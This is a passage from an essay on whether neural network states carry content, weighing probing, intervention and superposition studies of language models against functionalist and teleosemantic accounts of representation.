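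So these neurons affect predictions about places and dates, which is good evidence for the second step. It is less clear what information the model is using. For seven of the ten passages on the Etna list, the next word was "Europe," "Western" or "Southern," so that neuron may carry only the information that a place is in Europe. The passages for the other space neuron were all about climate, mostly in the tropics. And when Gurnee and Tegmark switched off the neuron that had shifted the predicted decade, most of the passages where the model's predictions got worse required it to predict the title of a song or album, not a date.

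The results also don't settle whether the states are about places or about text that mentions places. Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier researchers had recovered the rough relative positions of places from statistics on which words occur together.

For the third step, the Wikipedia test is more useful than the test with decades, because it measures the same kind of loss that training lowered. If a neuron lowers the loss on text like the training data, training probably helped to keep it that way. But the ten worst passages don't show that the neuron lowers the loss on average. Even if it does, that present benefit doesn't show that training kept the neuron because of it, as with the first zebra's stripes.

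Gurnee and Tegmark suggest studying versions of a model saved at different points in training, to see when separate facts about the locations of places become a coherent geometry. Researchers could also intervene on each version to test whether using this information lowers the loss. If it began to do so early in training, and the relevant weights then grew stronger, this would be fairly direct evidence that training favored using it.

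### Information that the task doesn't need

A network can carry information that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks, older in design than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help these networks choose the right answer.

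The probes could still read tense from the networks' activity. In the simplest type of network, a probe was right 82.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent when the probe was applied to a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would have been right half the time. Across the four types of network, the largest difference was about two percentage points.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings the networks started with, which are lists of numbers, one list for each word, learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network with random embeddings and trained it on the ordinary task, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 84 to 60 percent. So the information about tense may be like an ostrich's wings. Earlier training may have favored it because tense helps to predict which words occur together,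 but the later task did nothing to maintain it.

Previous training doesn't explain everything. In an artificial task, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it varied independently of the right answers. This can happen because a network starts with random weights, and a random mixture of its inputs still carries a lot of information about them. Training need not remove that information if it doesn't hurt performance.

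Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a network needs the information it carries. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions a network trained only to sort images by the type of object they show. A linear probe can read an object's pose from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output layers. The probe can't show whether the network works out the pose in order to discount it when identifying the object, or whether the pose just becomes easier to read as a side effect of other processing.

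### Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

Networks can encode more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has only two units for three features, say music, Europe and the past tense. Each feature has its own pattern of activity:

- music: (1, 0)
- Europe: (−0.5, 0.87)
- past tense: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. When only music is present, the reading is 1 for music and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The next layer can treat negative readings as zero, so two units are enough for three features.

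The unit on the left responds to all three features, although they are unrelated. If the features rarely occur together, sharing units may lower the loss, and training would then favor it. But when music and Europe do occur together, the reading for each falls to 0.5. This interference is a harmful, incidental effect of the sharing.

Suppose a researcher sets the left unit to zero to find out what it does. The reading for music disappears, while the readings for Europe and the past tense only fall from 1 to 0.75. The researcher might conclude that the unit is for music, although it helps to encode all three features. Gurnee and Tegmark expect superposition to make single neurons the wrong level of analysis in general. Superposition might also explain why switching off a neuron that tracks dates interfered with titles.

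Newer methods therefore tend to look for patterns across many units. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to do this. Researchers can record the model's activity on inputs related to a concept, or they can score its outputs for the concept and look for the pattern that best accounts for the scores. They can also have an algorithm find recurring patterns and then work out what those patterns correspond to. This last approach avoids guessing in advance what the network encodes, but finding a recurring pattern shows only that the information is present. Researchers still have to intervene on the pattern to test whether the network uses that information.

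### What would count as a representation?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

- The pattern carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform a task.
- The pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough for the first criterion. To test for use, a researcher should reduce the information about the property, leave other information alone, and check that performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99 percent probability and "are" 1 percent. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should become unsure, perhaps giving 50 percent to each. If it gives 99 percent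 to "was," its performance may also get worse, but the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the information instead of removing it. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher adjusts the model's activity until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activity misrepresented the word.

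This is much better evidence than a probe's mistake, because it links the error to the network's own processing. It also provides the evidence Landau and Keren ask for about a state's causal role and how it contributes to success and failure. But success and failure depend on the task, and Harding stipulates a task instead of deriving it from the network's history. A network whose weights matched a trained network's by chance would therefore pass the same tests.

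Nonfunctionalists could adopt Harding's criteria for this reason and say that a state can have content once it reaches the second step. They would then need to explain why the chosen task sets the standard, since we can usually describe another task at which the same output would be a success, as with the calculator that displays "13."

Yetman's conditions for representation, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), are that a state carries information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enables robust behavior, and that the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman doesn't also require that misrepresentation be possible. Behavior is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. For example, a map of Toronto helps a person get from any part of the city to any other, not just from the station to one shopping mall.

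Yetman leaves out misrepresentation partly because it need not cause failure. If a map shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, someone who drives only on the highways will do as well as with a perfect map. That is true, but the example relies on the map being wrong about the other streets, so it doesn't show that something could be a map without being able to misrepresent.

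Yetman also discusses evidence from behavior alone. Li and colleagues trained a language model on records of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. When they tested it on ordinary games, including lines of play it had never seen, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. A model that only looked up stored answers could hardly have done this. But the result doesn't show which internal states carry information about the board, so it can only supplement interventions.

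### How can an intervention mislead?

An intervention can push a network into a state that never occurs naturally. Setting a neuron to zero may do this if the neuron is usually active, and so may holding it at the same value for every token in the prompt, as Gurnee and Tegmark did in their test with decades. Later layers then receive combinations of activity that never occurred in training, and their response may reveal little about what they normally do. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but that wouldn't show that the damaged tissue carried content about prey.

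Harding suggests making the smallest change that has the intended effect on the probes and comparing it with random changes of the same size. Harding reports that Elazar and colleagues did something similar in 2020, using a method called amnesic probing. They removed the part of the activity that carried a property and compared the result with that of removing a random part with the same number of dimensions. If both removals did equal harm, the harm would not be evidence that the network used the property.

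Conversely, an intervention may have no effect even though the network normally uses the information. Most people can live with one kidney, although both normally filter their blood. Similarly, if two groups of neurons carry the same date, the network may still get the date right after a researcher silences one group. The researcher may also remove the information only in the form that the probe can read, leaving it in another form that the network uses.

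Harding describes one remedy from Tucker and colleagues, who randomly hide parts of the network's activity while training a probe. The probe then can't rely on a single copy of the information, so it is more likely to find the others. Even so, an intervention with no effect is fairly weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information. How a network was trained can be better evidence about function. Tense never varied in Ravichander and colleagues' restricted training, so that training can't have favored using tense to choose the right answers, whatever the result of an intervention.

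### Is unused information a kind of content?

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things that people often confuse. A state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the system could use, and the system may actually use it. Signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them heavily before that information is easy to use. For a rat trying to get through a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to read from its brain activity but of no use.

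They then distinguish three notions of representation: as information, as something usable and as something used. They don't think any one of these is correct for every purpose. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which notion the visitors had in mind and which they relied on in publications. Some relied on a less demanding notion in publications than the one they had in mind, but nobody relied on a more demanding one.

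Smoke carries information but is never in error, and the same seems true of a state that a network doesn't use. Suppose a network trained on the past-tense pairs receives a present-tense sentence and goes into a state that usually accompanies the past tense. A probe will then give the wrong answer, but if the network doesn't use tense, its own processing has not gone wrong. So unused information of this sort seems to be natural information rather than nonfunctional content.

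A nonfunctionalist might reply that information can be content as soon as it is usable. Baker and colleagues allow for misrepresentation when information is merely usable. For instance, people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and we can call the brain activity mistaken if we assume that its task is to detect people, but that assumption gives the activity a function. If we instead call the activity wrong because a simple decoder would misread it, the error depends on which decoder we choose. Neither approach gives the nonfunctionalist a standard of error that comes from the network itself.

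A more promising candidate for nonfunctional content is information that a network uses even though training never favored that use. Researchers could try to produce a case by training a network, with random embeddings, only on pairs of past-tense sentences. They would then test it, without changing its weights, on pairs in which the right answer depends on tense. If it did better than chance, and removing the tense information made its answers worse in the way Harding requires, the network would be using tense to get the answers right even though its training couldn't have favored this.

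A teleosemanticist could reply that training favored a more general ability to compare sentences, and that the state gets its content from the function of whatever reads it. Researchers could test this reply by training other networks that carry the same information about tense but whose later layers have learned a task that involves no comparison. If only the networks that had learned to compare sentences used tense successfully, the reply would look right. If the others did too, it would be much harder to trace the content to a function that training had provided.
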